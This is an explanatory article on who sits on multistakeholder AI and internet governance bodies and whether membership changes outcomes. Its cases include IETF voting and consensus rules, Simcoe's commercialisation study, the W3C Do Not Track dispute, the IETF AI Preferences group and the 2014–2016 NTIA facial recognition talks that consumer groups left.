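# Who sits on multistakeholder AI bodies, and does membership change outcomes?

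## What these bodies are and how their members' influence can be tested

A multistakeholder body is a group in which at least two kinds of actor, such as companies, governments, campaign groups and academics, take part in making a norm or giving advice on a matter of public concern. Many such bodies work on artificial intelligence. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that large technology firms founded in 2016, includes companies, rights groups and universities. Engineers, officials and a few consumer and labour advocates work on the European standards that will fill in the technical detail of the EU's AI Act. Supporters of mixed membership usually argue that people who know different things will write better rules, and that outsiders will accept a rule more readily if someone like them had a seat on the body. Both are empirical claims that are hard to test.

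Multistakeholder bodies differ from intergovernmental bodies, where only states are members and their diplomats negotiate the treaty or recommendation, and from industry consortia, where only firms are members. The categories overlap in practice, because many intergovernmental organisations consult outsiders before their member states decide. Global Challenges Foundation's *Multistakeholderism Filling the Global Governance Gap* (2023) calls that arrangement "ancillary" and uses "executive" for bodies in which the mixed group itself governs.

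### Three facts about any body

To understand who has power in a multistakeholder body, it helps to know who may sit on it, who makes its decisions, and what force its output has. The label "multistakeholder" reveals little about this. These three questions are lightly adapted from those that *Varieties of Participation in Complex Governance* (Fung, 2006) applies to town meetings, school councils and public hearings.

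A body can open its seats to anyone, fill them by lot, or invite people to take them. Most participants in AI bodies are what Fung calls professional stakeholders, meaning officials and the paid representatives of organised interests. Participants may also have no say in the decision. At most public hearings, for example, officials promise only to hear testimony and consider it later.

A statement of AI principles is not binding. A voluntary technical standard can become binding if customers write it into their contracts. A harmonised standard, which is a European standard requested by the European Commission, has legal effect once it is cited in the EU's Official Journal, because firms that follow it are then presumed to comply with the law. Conveners are not always clear about how binding their work will be. Nanjira Sambuli, a policy researcher, complained in the Carnegie Council's *Five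 Challenges with Multistakeholder Initiatives on AI* (2021) that participants often cannot tell whether an initiative is meant to consult or to enforce decisions.

### Five ways of deciding

At the IEEE, an association of engineers that also publishes standards, individuals can hold votes. Under its "individual method", participants act on their own qualifications and experience, and each has one vote. IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual* requires 75% of the balloting group to return a ballot and 75% of those voting yes or no to approve. A "no" without comments is left out of the approval calculation. No interest category, such as producers or users, may fill more than a third of the group. A category of that size can still block a standard, because approval cannot exceed 67% if all its members vote no with comments. But individuals choose their own category, so the one-third limit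 guarantees less balance than it appears to.

Because an engineer's employer may well be paying for them to attend, IEEE SA's *Standards Board Bylaws* require participants to disclose employers and sponsors. If one party dominates a group, the default remedy is to count the votes of everyone affiliated with it as one. The IEEE also has an "entity method", under which companies, agencies and universities hold the votes and instruct their representatives.

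In ISO and the IEC, the two main international standards bodies, countries hold the votes. Under the 2026 ISO/IEC rules, a draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes cast by the committee's participating countries are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Abstentions do not count, so when only participating countries vote, the limit on votes against is the stricter condition. If 30 countries vote, 8 votes against defeat a draft that the other 22 support. A company or charity that wants to change the result has to work through its national delegation, which casts a single vote. CEN, the European counterpart, also votes by country but weights the votes.

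The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical protocols, prefers to decide by consensus, as judged by a chair. A working group's chair can declare "rough consensus" after finding that the group has truly considered and answered an objection. Resnick (2014) argues in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* that five people for and a hundred against might still be rough consensus, because what counts is whether the objections have answers.

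Appointed chairs can also write the text themselves, as they did for the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (the kind of model behind chatbots). Participants sent in comments, and the chairs decided what to do with them.

Finally, a member may only be able to advise. ISO and IEC committees admit outside organisations as "liaisons", which can comment but not vote. Under the ISO/IEC rules, a committee must treat a liaison's comments as it would a country's. The most privileged liaisons can also appoint experts to the working group that prepares the draft, and those experts may even lead the project. Someone who helps write a text for two years without a vote may well shape it more than a delegation that only votes to approve it at the end.

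### Twelve seats

Suppose a committee has twelve members, six from companies and six from civil society, meaning non-profit groups that speak for consumers, workers, rights or other public interests. Approving a text takes a two-thirds majority, or eight votes, so five votes can block it. Either side can block a text with a vote to spare, but neither can pass one alone. If each side votes as a bloc, a text passes only if both sides already prefer it to having no text.

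Real blocs have soft edges. Score every possible text for strictness from 0 to 10. Suppose the six companies would accept texts up to 4, 5, 5, 5, 6 and 7, while the six civil society members would accept nothing weaker than 2, 3, 4, 4, 4 and 4. (A campaign group can sensibly prefer no rule to a feeble one that lends firms respectability.) The votes then fall like this:

| Strictness of text | Company votes | Civil society votes | Total | Two-thirds rule | Unanimity |
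|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 7 | fails | fails |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 8 | passes | fails |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 | passes | passes |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 11 | passes | fails |
| 6 | 2 | 6 | 8 | passes | fails |
| 7 | 1 | 6 | 7 | fails | fails |

Under the two-thirds rule, anything from 3 to 6 can pass. Each side needs two votes from the other, so the second most flexible member on each side sets one end of the range. The voting rule doesn't determine which outcome within that range is adopted. A drafter who can offer a single take-it-or-leave-it text can get either a 3 or a 6 passed.

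Under unanimity, only a 4 can pass. If the most reluctant company then refuses anything above 3, the range that can pass by two-thirds does not change, but no text can pass unanimously, and one member in twelve can dictate terms. Resnick says the IETF settles for rough consensus because full consensus would let one person stop the process by continuing to refuse.

Consensus, as standards bodies practise it, falls between the two. ISO/IEC define it as general agreement without sustained opposition "by any important part of the concerned interests", and add that sustained opposition is not a right of veto. A lone objector still has more influence than an outvoted member, because the committee's leaders must hear the objection and try in good faith to resolve it. How much more depends on the leaders, who decide whose opposition is important.

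In the same example, if the companies gain a seventh seat at civil society's expense, the five remaining civil society members can still block. If the companies gain an eighth, they no longer need anyone else's vote. A change in membership may therefore have no effect on the result or give one group full control over it, and readers can't tell which from a list of members unless they also know the voting rule.

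### Legitimacy, and three levels of outcome

A member who changes no wording may still change how people receive the text. The standard terms for discussing this come from the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf. In *Problem Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU* (2006), he argues that beliefs about legitimacy give people a reason to comply with a policy that hurts their interests, even when they could easily avoid the penalty. He identifies two sources of such beliefs in modern democracies. Input legitimacy is trust that those who govern respond to what the governed want, or "government by the people". Output legitimacy is trust that the policies will generally solve common problems effectively, or "government for the people".

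For Scharpf, output legitimacy has to rest on features of the institution, such as independent courts or divided powers, that will generally keep policy directed at the common interest. People often misread it as satisfaction with results, a reading he rejects in a footnote. One good guideline therefore does not give a body output legitimacy in his sense. He also argues that safeguards against abuse add veto positions, which reduce the capacity to act. The twelve seats illustrate this tension.

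Scharpf was writing about states and the EU, which, unlike private initiatives, derive their authority at least indirectly from elections. *Input and Output Legitimacy of Multi-Stakeholder Initiatives* (Mena and Palazzo, 2012) adapts his concepts of input and output legitimacy into criteria for bodies made up mainly of corporations and civil society groups. The input criteria are inclusion, procedural fairness, an orientation towards consensus, and transparency. The output criteria are how widely the rules apply, whether they work, and whether anyone enforces them. Of these seven criteria, only inclusion is directly about who sits on the body.

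The two kinds of legitimacy can also conflict. Kruuse, Tangbæk and colleagues, in *Navigating Input and Output Legitimacy in Multi-stakeholder Initiatives*, start from the premise that input legitimacy requires a wide range of organisations with differing interests. In the twelve-seat committee, wider differences would leave fewer texts that could pass. "Legitimacy" can also mean either that people accept a body or that they ought to, and *Beyond Black and White* (2024) criticises research on these initiatives for using the term unclearly. A survey can measure acceptance but cannot establish that the body deserves it.

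Apart from legitimacy, membership could affect the text a body produces, its members' conduct, and the public. Suppose a body on face recognition changes its text by adding a clause that asks vendors to test accuracy across skin tones. Members' conduct changes if the vendors then run the tests and hold back products that fail. The public benefits if police arrest fewer innocent people as a result, which depends partly on police forces and vendors that never joined. Each of these effects needs its own evidence. *Multistakeholder Initiatives on Sustainability*, a review of 293 articles, divides its field in a roughly similar way, into the inputs to creating and governing initiatives, their institutionalisation, and their impact.

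### Four tests and the selection problem

To know whether a member mattered, one would need to know what the body would have produced with different members, which nobody can observe. Writers on AI ethics have often drawn conclusions without a substitute for that comparison. Heymans and Heyman (2024), in *Identifying stakeholder motivations in normative AI governance*, note that several critics suspect political motives behind AI guidelines and policy documents but lack a robust method for showing them from anything beyond the documents themselves. Four tests provide somewhat better evidence of whether members influenced an outcome.

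A researcher can compare successive drafts with the comments submitted between them to see whose requests were adopted. Formal standards bodies produce good records for this. At IEEE SA, for instance, the group that handles comments on a draft must record whether it accepted, revised or rejected each proposed change, and explain why if it did not accept the change as written. The method misses influence that comes before any comments. For example, a drafter may leave a clause out of the first version because they expect a powerful member to object. The method can also credit a member with a change that the drafter had already planned.

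Comparing two bodies that wrote on the same subject with different members avoids part of this problem, because the whole text is then evidence. But the bodies will usually also differ in other ways, such as their mandate, their deadline or the legal force of what they write.

Researchers can test members' influence by comparing a body's drafts before and after members leave or are excluded. If a draft is weaker after campaign groups walk out, the loss of their influence could be the cause. But groups tend to walk out when they are already losing, so they may have left because a weaker draft was already coming.

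Statistical studies look for patterns across many bodies, such as whether those with civil society representatives on the board write stricter rules. In survey experiments, researchers describe a body to respondents, vary its membership at random, and ask how much they would trust it. Because the descriptions are randomly assigned, differences in trust can be attributed to the membership described. However, these experiments measure opinion and don't show whether the members would have changed a text or anyone's conduct.

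Apart from such experiments, all of these tests are subject to selection bias, because members choose which bodies to join and founders choose whom to invite. Suppose a study finds that bodies with campaign groups as members have stricter rules. The groups may have won those rules. They may also have joined only where strict rules were already likely, because they have few staff and want to protect their reputations. Or a founder who already wanted strict rules may have invited them. The bias can also run the other way. If campaign groups join the bodies where industry resists most, they will sit on bodies with weak rules and appear to have had no influence, even if they kept the rules from being weaker still.

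Fung points out that even when meetings are open to anyone, the people who attend tend to be wealthier and better educated than the public, or to have special interests or stronger views. Some bodies also restrict entry. At ISO/IEC, an organisation becomes a liaison only if two-thirds of the participating countries that vote agree to have it. Sambuli wrote for the Carnegie Council that the conveners of AI bodies define the issues as well as choosing whom to approach. She counted around 600 soft-law (non-binding) mechanisms in technology governance, so many that working out which to join can be a full-time job, and small groups cannot spare anyone to do it. If a company funds the governments and charities that sit beside it, several members may promote the same position even though the membership list looks varied.

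The clearest evidence would come from seats that changed hands for reasons unrelated to the text being drafted, such as a charity giving up its seat after losing an unrelated grant, but such cases are rare. Otherwise, a claim of influence is more credible when a dated record shows what the member asked for, what the draft contained at that point, and who opposed the request.

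## How internet standards bodies decided and whose presence counted

Internet standards bodies keep unusually good records of who asked for what. The IETF publishes its drafts, minutes and mailing lists online. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes standards for web pages and browsers, and ICANN, which coordinates domain names, also do much of their work in public. The IETF relies on a chair's judgement to reach decisions, while W3C member organisations can vote on an appeal and ICANN gives each interest group a fixed number of votes.

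### Rough consensus and the cost of taking part

Anyone can join an IETF working group by subscribing to its mailing list. *Part III*, a chapter written for lawyers who advise on standards, calls the IETF "the extreme version" of open membership because it has no formal members. Participants post proposals, called Internet-Drafts, and argue about them by email and at three IETF-wide meetings a year. If the chair finds rough consensus, the group gets a "last call" for comments. The draft then goes to a steering group of about twenty people, mostly long-time participants, who ask the whole IETF for comments and can send the draft back.

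*Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe 2010) describes rough consensus as the dominant view of a group, which implies support from well over 51% of active participants. That is hard to reconcile with Resnick's claim that five people in favor and a hundred against might still be rough consensus. But headcounts on an open mailing list mean little anyway, because a company that wanted a majority could subscribe a hundred employees.

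Joining the IETF is free, but attending its meetings in person is expensive. Following its AI Preferences group in person from autumn 2025 to November 2026 would have meant travelling to Zürich, Montreal, Toronto, Vienna and San Francisco, among other places. People can take part remotely, but the meetings matter because that is where the group made progress, with little between them, as co-chair Mark Nottingham said of its interim meetings in March 2026, according to minutes from the IETF (2026). Employers are the obvious source of money for this much travel. Using email addresses, Simcoe estimated that the share of IETF participants from private-sector organisations rose from about half in 1993 to over 80% by 2001.

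### What commercial participation did to the pace of agreement

Simcoe, an economist, used that shift to test whether commercial interests slow a committee down. The study appeared in the *American Economic Review* in 2012, and the June 2010 manuscript describes the method and estimates in detail.

It starts with a bargaining model. Each committee member sponsors a rival design, and all must accept one before it becomes the standard. Everyone gains from a better design, but the winner gains something extra, such as patent royalties or not having to rebuild a product. The winner can offer the losers concessions. A loser accepts a design of quality x if

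π(x, 0) + γb ≥ βV

where π(x, 0) is what the design is worth to a loser, b is the concession, γ is the fraction of its value that reaches the loser, and βV is the discounted value of carrying on bargaining. Some delay is useful here, because designs improve with time. If winning brings no private benefit, or if concessions work as well as cash (γ = 1), the committee stops at the right moment. If winning is lucrative and concessions are clumsy, losers hold out for too long.

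Simcoe measured how much money was at stake by each working group's "suit-share", the percentage of email domains on its mailing list in the year before a draft first appeared that ended in .com or .net. The average was 73%. The data cover 3,521 drafts that working groups received between 1993 and 2003, of which 2,601 were revised at least once.

Commercial groups might also handle harder technology than less commercial ones, which would make a simple comparison misleading, so Simcoe used the IETF's other publications as a control. Besides standards, working groups publish "informational" and "experimental" documents, which go through the same review but carry no endorsement, so firms have less reason to fight over them. Technical difficulty or a slow chair should delay both kinds of document, while a fight over who wins should mainly delay the standards.

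In the main comparison, of 773 standards and 393 other documents, each additional percentage point of suit-share widened the gap in time to agreement by 7.8 days. Simcoe tried several alternatives:

| Comparison | Extra days per percentage point | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Standards against other documents | 7.8 | 1.9 |
| Same, with the two sets matched on observable traits | 6.8 | 1.9 |
| Matched, and only within the same working group | 5.4 | 2.1 |
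| Adjusted for authors switching between tracks | 12.3 | 5.9 |
| Standards alone, without the control documents | 4.2 | 1.5 |

The adjustment for switching is needed because an author whose standard meets fierce resistance may publish it as an informational document instead. One draft intended as a standard went through 48 revisions before it was published as an informational document. Simcoe estimated the author's original intention from whether the first version used the formal requirement words, such as "MUST", that standards rely on.

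Suit-share rose by about 30 points over the period, so Simcoe concludes that commercialisation added nearly eight months to a typical standard, which took a little over two years on average. In the main comparison, each point of suit-share made standards about 4.5 days slower and the other documents 3.3 days faster, and the eight-month figure is based on the 7.8-day difference. For standards alone, 30 points would have added about four and a half months. The eight-month figure is right only if whatever sped up the other documents would otherwise have sped up the standards too.

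The effect was largest in the groups working on applications, where new products were appearing quickly, and close to zero in some others. The gap between standards and other documents was also about five months longer when an author came from a university or non-profit. Simcoe's explanation is that these authors have less to trade than a large firm, which can cross-license patents or give way in one committee to gain in another. But when he compared drafts only within the same group, that difference shrank to three months and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

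The study is good evidence that commercial stakes slow agreement. It is weaker evidence about the effect of membership, because a valuable technology attracts both company engineers and arguments, and the commercial stakes would remain if the engineers left. The study also does not measure whether the companies got the text they wanted. In earlier versions of the paper, standards that took longer were also cited more often, but this could mean either that the arguments improved them or that people argue longer about important standards.

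### Human rights advocates among the engineers

Corinne Cath and Niels ten Oever, two researchers who spent years inside the IETF, give the closest accounts of what advocates did there. Cath, an anthropologist, describes a culture that undercuts the IETF's formal openness. Debate is abrasive, newcomers have to learn who matters, and many engineers regard protocols as technical objects that politics should leave alone. Ten Oever argues that the engineers' governing norm is the voluntary interconnection of networks, and that they readily accept human rights proposals that fit this norm but resist or reinterpret those that conflict with it.

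Both also took part in the Human Rights Protocol Considerations group, which ten Oever co-chaired. The group belongs to the Internet Research Task Force, a sister body that does research and cannot issue standards. In 2017 the group published ten Oever and Cath's *Research into Human Rights Protocol Considerations*. It links features of protocols to particular rights and gives designers questions to ask, such as whether a protocol makes it easier to identify or block someone. Revised guidelines followed in 2024.

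The group gave engineers a vocabulary, and its volunteers reviewed some drafts, but the IETF never made a human rights review compulsory. Every RFC, the IETF's name for a published document, must have a section on security, but an author can ignore the human rights questions without consequence. The IETF declared pervasive monitoring an attack in May 2014, before the group had a charter, so the group shouldn't get credit for the IETF's turn towards encryption after Edward Snowden's disclosures about surveillance. Cath and ten Oever had unusually good access. They also wrote the group's main document, so they had an interest in its success, which makes their fairly pessimistic conclusions more credible.

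### Two cases at the W3C

Organisations pay dues to join the W3C, and most of its working groups are open to any member. In 2011 it set up a group to standardise Do Not Track, a signal browsers would send to request that websites not track the user. Privacy advocates, browser makers and advertising companies all joined the group.

Sending the signal was easy, but the members disagreed about what a website should do when it received one. Advocates wanted companies to stop collecting most data about people's movements between sites. Advertisers were more willing to stop showing targeted adverts than to stop collecting data, which they wanted for purposes such as measurement. Then in 2012 Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer would send the signal by default, and advertisers objected that a default did not express anyone's choice.

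In July 2013 the chairs rejected the advertising industry's proposed text as the basis for further work. Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford researcher and one of the signal's leading advocates, resigned that month, frustrated by the lack of progress. The Digital Advertising Alliance, the main US industry coalition, left in September. The remaining members continued for years and produced a specification, but few websites honoured it. The W3C closed the group in January 2019.

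When the advertisers left, the standard lost the compliance it needed, which was not the case when consumer groups left the US facial recognition talks. The chairs could overrule the advertisers on the text but could not make an advertising network obey it. Keeping the advertisers out from the start would probably have produced a stricter specification sooner but would not have changed the outcome. A later signal, Global Privacy Control, did better in California largely because state regulators treat it as a legally valid request to opt out of the sale of personal data.

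Encrypted Media Extensions is a standard that lets a web page play copy-protected video through a decryption component in the browser. Netflix, Google and Microsoft employees edited the text. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, joined the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) to oppose the standard. When EFF could not stop the work, it proposed that members promise not to use laws against breaking copy protection to sue people, such as security researchers, who might break it for legitimate reasons. The members did not agree on a compromise.

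In July 2017 the W3C's director, Tim Berners-Lee, decided to publish the standard without such a promise. EFF gathered enough support to force the first appeal vote in the consortium's history. That September, a majority of the members who voted supported publication, and EFF resigned.

EFF had all the powers of a W3C member, including formal objection, appeal and a vote, but the promise it wanted never became a condition of the standard. The major browsers already included the feature, so a successful appeal would have denied it the W3C's endorsement without removing it from browsers. EFF's membership did put the dispute on the record and make other members take a position.

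### Fixed vote shares at ICANN

ICANN's council for generic domain names, such as those ending in .com and .org, leaves much less to a chair's discretion. It has two voting houses. The house for companies under contract to ICANN has seven votes: three for registries, which run the domains, three for registrars, which sell names to the public, and one for an independent appointee. The other house has six votes for commercial users, six for non-commercial users and one for another appointee, making thirteen.

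A policy that binds the contracted companies normally needs a supermajority, which means either two-thirds of each house, or three-quarters of one house and a majority of the other.

In March 2019 the council voted on what registrars should collect and publish about the owners of domain names. ICANN had long required a public directory of owners' names and contact details, which EU privacy law had made legally risky. Trademark owners and many businesses wanted to keep access to the data to pursue counterfeiters and fraudsters. The new policy passed even though their representatives cast four votes against it, all in the thirteen-member house.

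Nine of thirteen votes is 69%, just over two-thirds. A fifth opponent would have cut support to 62%, but the policy would still have passed by the other route because the contracted companies' house supported it. The opponents needed seven votes to stop it. The three registrars, however, could have denied the policy a supermajority by joining the four opponents. Support would then have been four of seven votes in the registrars' own house and nine of thirteen in the other, too low for either route.

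The trademark owners may still have influenced the text, since they had taken part in the group that drafted it. But at the final vote, three registrars had a veto that four business and trademark representatives lacked, purely because of how ICANN had divided the seats. One argument for this arrangement is that registries and registrars have to carry out the policy. It formalizes the kind of leverage that advertisers had over Do Not Track from outside the rules.

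### The AI Preferences group

Websites have long used a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, which pages to leave alone. A site owner may be happy to appear in search results but object to an AI company training a model on the same pages. In January 2025 the IETF chartered the AI Preferences group to write a common way for sites to state such preferences. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, traces the effort partly to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories commit to respecting machine-readable preferences.

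Nottingham and Suresh Krishnan chair the group. Paul Keller of Open Future, a European think tank, and Martin Thomson of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, edit its main draft, so neither a publisher nor a leading AI developer controls the wording. Cooper reports that staff from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have been active, while OpenAI has contributed very little. Common Crawl, a non-profit whose archive of web pages AI developers use for training, has taken part since before the charter. But attendance is hard to turn into influence. Of the 40 most recent messages in the IETF's mailing-list archive up to 6 November 2026, four were administrative notices, and Nottingham wrote 12 of the other 36.

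The group expected to finish by September 2025. According to the IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025), the last call that month brought objections so basic that the group had to reconsider its approach. Several participants pointed out that AI is a technique with many purposes. Search engines use it throughout their systems, so a website that refused "AI" might disappear from search by accident. The editors responded by defining categories according to what someone does with the content. Those categories have changed repeatedly:

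| Version | Categories of use |
|---|---|
| October 2025 proposal | Producing foundation models; AI output; search |
| August 2026 draft | AI model training; search |
| September 2026 draft | AI training; AI use; search |

The wording within the categories also changed. In August, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) defined training to cover any model "used to generate synthetic content". By September, Keller and Thomson had excluded training a model exclusively for non-generative tasks, such as ranking or classification, even if the model could generate text. A site that permits search also permits training AI for search alone, provided the results link to the original page, but this permission does not cover summaries.

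The members are closest to agreement on training. Search took longer and produced more heated arguments, Cooper writes, and the members are still arguing over whether and how a trained model may use a page to answer a question. Publishers could lose visitors if people read a chatbot's answer instead of the page, while developers want their products to draw on current pages. The September draft covers this under "AI use" but exempts material that the user provides directly. Pasting an article into a chatbot is presumably exempt, but the group has not settled whether giving it a link also counts as providing the material directly. In an October thread in the IETF's archive, a participant asks why the group is protecting "non-consensual" use of this kind.

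Some opponents object to the whole project. In *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF*, Noble (2026) sets out EFF's objection that such signals could become legally binding in some countries and would give website owners a veto over lawful crawling by researchers, archivists and accessibility tools. EFF also says that it and its allies have already defeated some of the most dangerous proposals at the IETF. That may be true, but EFF does not say which proposals, and the IETF's account of the 2025 last call does not name the people whose objections forced the rethink. Because the IETF works in the open, a reader could test the claim by comparing messages on the mailing list with changes in the drafts.

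On 30 October 2026, with the text still unfinished, Kevin Kelley of Anthropic submitted a much simpler proposal. A website could add a few lines to robots.txt asking all crawlers not to use its content for AI training. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they would support it. The IETF's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* page carries a notice that the draft has no formal standing, and anyone can submit such a draft. Cooper argues that with those four companies behind it, the proposal could become the standard in practice whatever the working group decides.

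Website owners already have reasons to switch to the new signal. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reports that Microsoft will stop treating two older tags as an AI opt-out on 1 March 2027. Google will also apply the new signal to "grounding", the use of retrieved pages to support an answer, for its Gemini models. Google has therefore decided part of a question for its own products while the working group is still debating it.

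The group did influence this proposal, which takes its definition of AI training from the vocabulary that Keller and Thomson edit. But the proposal has no equivalent signal for search, which Cooper finds notable because Google and Microsoft together account for almost all web search. As of early November 2026, the vocabulary was on its ninth version and still carried a warning that it did not reflect consensus. The group had missed its revised August deadline, had sessions scheduled at the IETF's San Francisco meeting later in November, and was asking members about another meeting in February 2027.

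## The US facial recognition talks that consumer groups left

In February 2014 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, began hosting talks on how companies should use facial recognition. No federal law dealt specifically with the technology. The White House had published a Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights in 2012 and wanted companies and advocates to negotiate codes of conduct applying it to particular industries. NTIA scheduled meetings on facial recognition up to June 2014, but the talks ran until June 2016. The main consumer and privacy groups left a year before the talks ended.

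### An open door and a voluntary code

Anyone could take part in the talks. NTIA's notice for the June 2015 meeting, *Multistakeholder Process To Develop Consumer Data Privacy Code of Conduct* (2015), invited the public and the press and offered a webcast, with a phone line and polling for remote participants. The agency promised a "consensus-driven" process but set no voting threshold and did not say who would decide whether consensus existed.

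A finished code would have bound only the companies that publicly committed to it, so each company could refuse its obligations whatever the meeting agreed. In *Multistakeholder Process To Develop Consumer Data Privacy Codes of Conduct* (2012), NTIA said it expected such a commitment to be legally enforceable against any company under the jurisdiction of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection regulator. NTIA wanted broad consensus partly to give the code legitimacy, and it thought companies were unlikely to adopt a code they had serious reservations about.

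Facebook and Microsoft sent people, as did trade associations such as the Interactive Advertising Bureau and NetChoice, which represents e-commerce firms. The participants drafted the code themselves. NTIA's *Proposed Stakeholder-Drafted Text* (2014), compiled that November, credits each proposal to its author. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) wrote that a company "must" disclose how long it keeps data, and IBIA, the biometrics industry's trade association, proposed "should" instead. The ACLU also wrote that companies must keep information securely, while three industry groups proposed versions of "reasonable" measures. The Marketing Research Association wanted the code to treat storing face images in a proprietary format as a form of encryption.

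At the December 2014 meeting, Jeff Chester of the Center for Digital Democracy, a privacy group, called the discussion of retention and security "incredibly premature" because the participants had not yet settled what rights consumers had, according to Next TV's *Stakeholders Vet Facial Recognition Guidelines*.

### The stranger on the street

The biggest of those rights was consent. When the participants met on 11 June 2015, they still had to decide whether companies could identify people unless they objected, or only if they had agreed. The advocates wanted prior agreement. To find out whether the industry would accept this in any situation, they asked about an extreme case in which a company that a person has never heard of tracks them along a public street and identifies them by name. The industry participants would not agree that even this required permission.

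The advocates left that meeting early and announced their withdrawal on 16 June, after 11 meetings and about 40 hours of talks. Newspapers counted nine groups. The joint statement that EFF (2015) published has nine signatories, but strictly they were eight organisations and one individual:

- American Civil Liberties Union
- Center for Democracy & Technology
- Center for Digital Democracy
- Common Sense Media
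- Consumer Action
- Consumer Federation of America
- Consumer Watchdog
- Electronic Frontier Foundation
- Alvaro Bedoya, who ran a privacy centre at Georgetown Law and gave his affiliation for identification only

Their position on identifying strangers was close to official advice. The FTC had already recommended that companies get express consent before identifying anonymous images of consumers, according to a summary on the legal news site JD Supra. An FTC official had presented its best practices to the group in March 2014.

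The industry's main reply came from Carl Szabo of NetChoice, who told Politico (*Facial recognition talks in turmoil as privacy groups bail*) that consumers should be able to control how their data is collected and shared, but that getting consent in advance each time would be onerous. He still expected agreement on transparency, notice, security and control over sharing. NTIA was disappointed, but its spokeswoman told CIO (*Privacy groups to quit US talks on facial recognition standards*) that the talks had made good progress, with constructive contributions from privacy advocates, and that several participants wanted to continue.

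Bedoya blamed the trade associations more than their members. In an article summarised in The Register's *In your face, US citizens! Govt can’t save you from corporate eyes* (2015), he argued that a company can lose customers if it misuses facial recognition, whereas an association has no product to damage and exists largely to resist regulation. He told CIO that Microsoft and Google had made better privacy choices long ago. Yet by his account, representatives of Microsoft and Facebook also rejected the consent proposal. Microsoft may have been willing to ask permission in its own products but unwilling to let a code require it.

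The detailed accounts of who refused what come from people who walked out, and NTIA's web page on the talks lists agendas and drafts but no minutes. The central claim is still believable because Szabo, in his reply, defended the refusal of prior consent rather than denying it.

### What the groups asked for and what they got

Six weeks later the remaining participants met to discuss two drafts, one from NetChoice and one from IBIA. The two associations presented the final draft in June 2016, according to NTIA's *Agenda* (2016).

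ACLU's *An Ethical Framework for Facial Recognition*, submitted in May 2014, is the fullest statement of what any departing group wanted. The table compares it with the NetChoice draft (NTIA's *Guidelines for the Collection and Use of Facial Recognition*) and the published result (NTIA's *Privacy Best Practice Recommendations For Commercial Facial Recognition Use*).

| Subject | ACLU proposal, May 2014 | NetChoice draft, July 2015 | Final text, June 2016 |
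|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Written, specific consent before a face enters a database | Notice, but no consent | No consent; companies "encouraged" to consider whether enrolment is voluntary |
| Sharing | Written consent before any sale or sharing | "Meaningful control" over sharing with people who would not otherwise have access | Companies "encouraged" to offer control over sharing with unaffiliated third parties that lack the data |
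| Retention | Disclose how long the company keeps data | No clause | Disclosures should generally describe retention practices |
| Deletion | A right to see, correct and delete data | No clause | Describe the process, if the company offers one |
| Barriers to access | No separate clause | A chance to challenge a decision that uses face data to bar someone | No chance to challenge; companies "encouraged" to consider whether face data may decide access to things such as jobs, credit or housing |

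The final text came closest to the ACLU's request on retention, where the ACLU had asked only for disclosure, not a maximum period. The text included nothing the groups had asked for on consent.

The sharing clause covers only "unaffiliated third parties", which by definition exclude a company's own users, employees, sister companies and suppliers. If an app let its users identify strangers, the clause would give those strangers no control over what the users received. The recommendation to post a notice applies only to premises that the company controls, so it does not cover public streets. The document also excludes security uses, such as spotting shoplifters. Before the walkout, the participants had been unable to agree on whether to make such an exception.

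NTIA had set out to get an enforceable code, but the resulting document uses "encouraged" nine times and never uses "must". If a company publicly committed to following it, the FTC would have almost nothing to enforce, except perhaps the clause that companies "should" protect the data with reasonable safeguards. Consumer Federation of America objected in its *Statement on NTIA Privacy Best Practice Recommendations for Commercial Facial Recognition Use* (2016) that even the clause on sharing left "control" undefined.

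### Did leaving weaken the text?

Because the advocates left on a known date, the industry's proposals from before and after can be compared. IBIA is the best case for this because it submitted text in 2014 and helped present the final draft. In the November 2014 compilation, it recommended a general notice even where cameras only count people or estimate their age and sex. The 2016 text excludes those uses from its scope. IBIA had also recommended encrypting stored and transmitted data and telling consumers about possible remedies, including deletion. The final version does not mention encryption, and on redress it only encourages companies to give consumers a way to contact them.

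NetChoice's position softened too. Its July 2015 draft said companies "should" give people control over sharing and a chance to challenge a barrier to access. Eleven months later, the text only encouraged companies to offer control over sharing and no longer included the chance to challenge a barrier.

This is consistent with the advocates' presence having preserved some concessions, but the 2014 passages were opening proposals that nobody had agreed to, and some clauses could have been lost simply because two drafts were merged. IBIA had also submitted a document called *Best Practice Recommendations for Commercial Biometric Use* by June 2014, a year before the walkout. The final text has nearly the same title, so it probably descends from that document. The industry had refused the consent rule while the advocates were still in the talks, so their departure cannot explain its absence.

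NetChoice's draft contained an exception for images connected with news, politics, sports and other matters of public interest. In a footnote, NetChoice attributed the exception to free-speech concerns that the ACLU and Bedoya had raised. But the Interactive Advertising Bureau had submitted almost the same wording in November 2014, so it is hard to tell who deserves credit. The exception would have loosened the rules, and the final text does not contain it.

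### Illinois, and what became of the best practices

Illinois and Texas already required companies to notify people and get their permission before scanning their faces or sharing their biometric information, according to a New York Times report reproduced in Consumer Watchdog's *Consumer Groups Back Out of Federal Talks on Face Recognition*. About one in eight Americans lived in the two states, according to a Georgetown researcher quoted by The Intercept (2015). The Illinois law, the Biometric Information Privacy Act, dates from 2008. A company that fully followed the 2016 best practices could still break the Illinois law by enrolling a customer's face without asking.

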